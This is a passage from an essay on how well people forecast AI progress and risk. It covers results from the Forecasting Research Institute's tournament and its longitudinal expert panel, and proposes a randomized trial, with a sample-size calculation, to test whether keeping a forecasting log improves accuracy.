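Individual forecasters from both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Someone who keeps a log could write the trend forecast beside their own and check after a few years whether departing from the trend had helped. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the differences between groups.

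The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on short-run questions gives little help in deciding whose p(doom) to trust.

With about 170 participants, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and a score based on so few outcomes depends a good deal on luck, which pushes any correlation toward zero. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

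The tournament is also limited as a test of logs because participants stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It therefore doesn't show how they would have revised their forecasts after the largest shift in public attention to AI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project does record revisions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI. The surveys began in June 2025 and should run for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom would probably never have kept a log on their own.

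Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. Nine months before, panelists had rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

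The gap between the groups therefore shrank by about half in nine months without an organized debate, whereas the two sides of the 2022 tournament barely converged in four months of argument. Events may change people's minds more than opponents' arguments do, but the comparison is loose because the 2022 disagreement was about danger and this one is about importance.

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one point. Most of this movement doesn't show in the averages. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so differences in the news don't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Some may have read the same events differently, and others may have answered in a hurry. The institute could distinguish between these explanations by asking a few dozen panelists the same question twice in one week, when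 real changes of mind should be rare.

The wave also produced unusually quick feedback on one forecast. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest reported horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

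Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so the median expert's forecast implied that the horizon would double every seven months. That matches the long-run average, but the experts seem to have missed that the pace had quickened, which Greenblatt had already reported in August 2025.

Todd, a panelist who joined in August 2025, has published an account of learning from his mistakes. He forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would achieve a certain kind of mathematical breakthrough by December 2027, and AI achieved one in September 2026.

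Todd traced his errors to two habits. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, in case progress slowed again. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings and therefore equal steps on a logarithmic scale. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

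This is how learning from a log should look, because the diagnosis is specific and other people can check it against the forecasts. But Todd's later forecasts were also easier because they covered shorter periods, and he made them in a year when anyone who switched to the faster trend would have done well. He might have noticed both habits from reading other people's work rather than from his log. Cotra has kept careful scorecards but underestimated the time horizon again in 2026.

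What forecasters learn from feedback can also depend on a question's exact wording. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The question stayed open because the models had already been released, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A panelist who had expected an early restriction could reasonably feel vindicated even though the question had not resolved in their favor.

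The same wave collected forecasts that could eventually be used to test how individuals update about catastrophe. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave the experts' forecast without either condition as 5%.

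By 2030 the panelists will know how fast AI progressed. Suppose a panelist put the risk at 10% if progress was rapid, progress turns out to be rapid, and the panelist then says 3%. Either they have learned something reassuring, or the 10% was never a firm belief. With a few hundred panelists, researchers could see whether these changes tend to go in one direction. If most panelists became much more worried than their conditional forecasts implied, that would be evidence for Carlsmith's suspicion that danger feels real only once it arrives. The survey is due to end in 2028, so someone would have to survey the panelists again.

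*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The panel should also reduce this shortage, because its monthly surveys produce dozens of questions that will resolve by 2030.

However, the panel can't show whether keeping a log helps, because everybody in it keeps one. If members improve, they may have learned from their records or just from watching AI develop for two more years. If people who join in 2027 forecast as well in their first month as those who have been answering since 2025, practice probably helps little. But newcomers might differ from the founding members in other ways, and founding members who lost interest will have left by then.

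### A trial that would answer the question

A proper test would start with people who follow AI closely and don't yet keep a log. Each person would take a first test of 20 forecasting questions and state a p(doom), which the researchers would store and not show them again. A computer would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups for a year.

| Group | Task each month | When a question resolves |
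|---|---|---|
| No log | Read eight questions about AI and some background | Learn the outcome |
| Plain log | Read the same material, then write a probability and a reason for each question | Learn the outcome |
| Scored log | Same as the plain log | Learn the outcome, reread the old entry, and see a Brier score and calibration table |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of recording, and comparing the plain and scored logs would show the effect of scoring and rereading. Everyone would see the same material and spend about half an hour a month on it, so extra reading couldn't explain the results.

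At the end of the year, everyone would forecast 40 new questions due within six months, half about AI and half about other subjects. The main outcome would be the average Brier score. The researchers should invite and pay everyone, including people who had abandoned their logs, to take this test. Otherwise the log groups would contain only the most diligent members and would look better for that reason. Participants should also take the test under supervision and without AI help, since their scores might otherwise reflect their chatbots' skill.

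The same session could test for other benefits and for costs. Participants would try to recall their original p(doom), which would show whether keeping a log had protected them from misremembering it. They would also revise a few estimates after seeing a good outside forecast, as in the experiment with the bowl of peas. If the log keepers revised their estimates less than the others did, they would be showing the commitment Falk and Zimmermann found.

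For a comparison of two groups with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's average Brier scores and δ is the difference worth detecting. The intervals that Doussau and colleagues report imply a σ of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, with about eight forecasts per expert. Forty forecasts would average out some of the luck, so 0.06 is a reasonable guess. An hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11% in the Good Judgment Project, and a log might well do less. An improvement of 5% on a score of 0.20 would make δ equal to 0.01.

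With those figures the formula gives about 565 people in each group. Adjusting for the first test would reduce this by a quarter if the correlation between the two tests were 0.5, but losing a quarter of the participants before the final test would cancel the reduction.

| Improvement in Brier score | People per group if σ = 0.06 | People per group if σ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 565 | 1,000 |
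| 0.02 | 140 | 250 |

A trial with three groups of 565 would need about 1,700 people, or a little over 2,000 after correcting for its two main comparisons. That is a large study, but the Good Judgment Project had 2,860 forecasters.

The calculation leaves out the error that comes from asking all the participants the same 40 questions. Surprises in AI tend to come together, so if keeping a log only made people more inclined to extend recent trends, they would look more or less skilled depending on whether those trends continued that year. Adding participants wouldn't fix this, so the researchers should give everyone a second set of 40 questions a year later.
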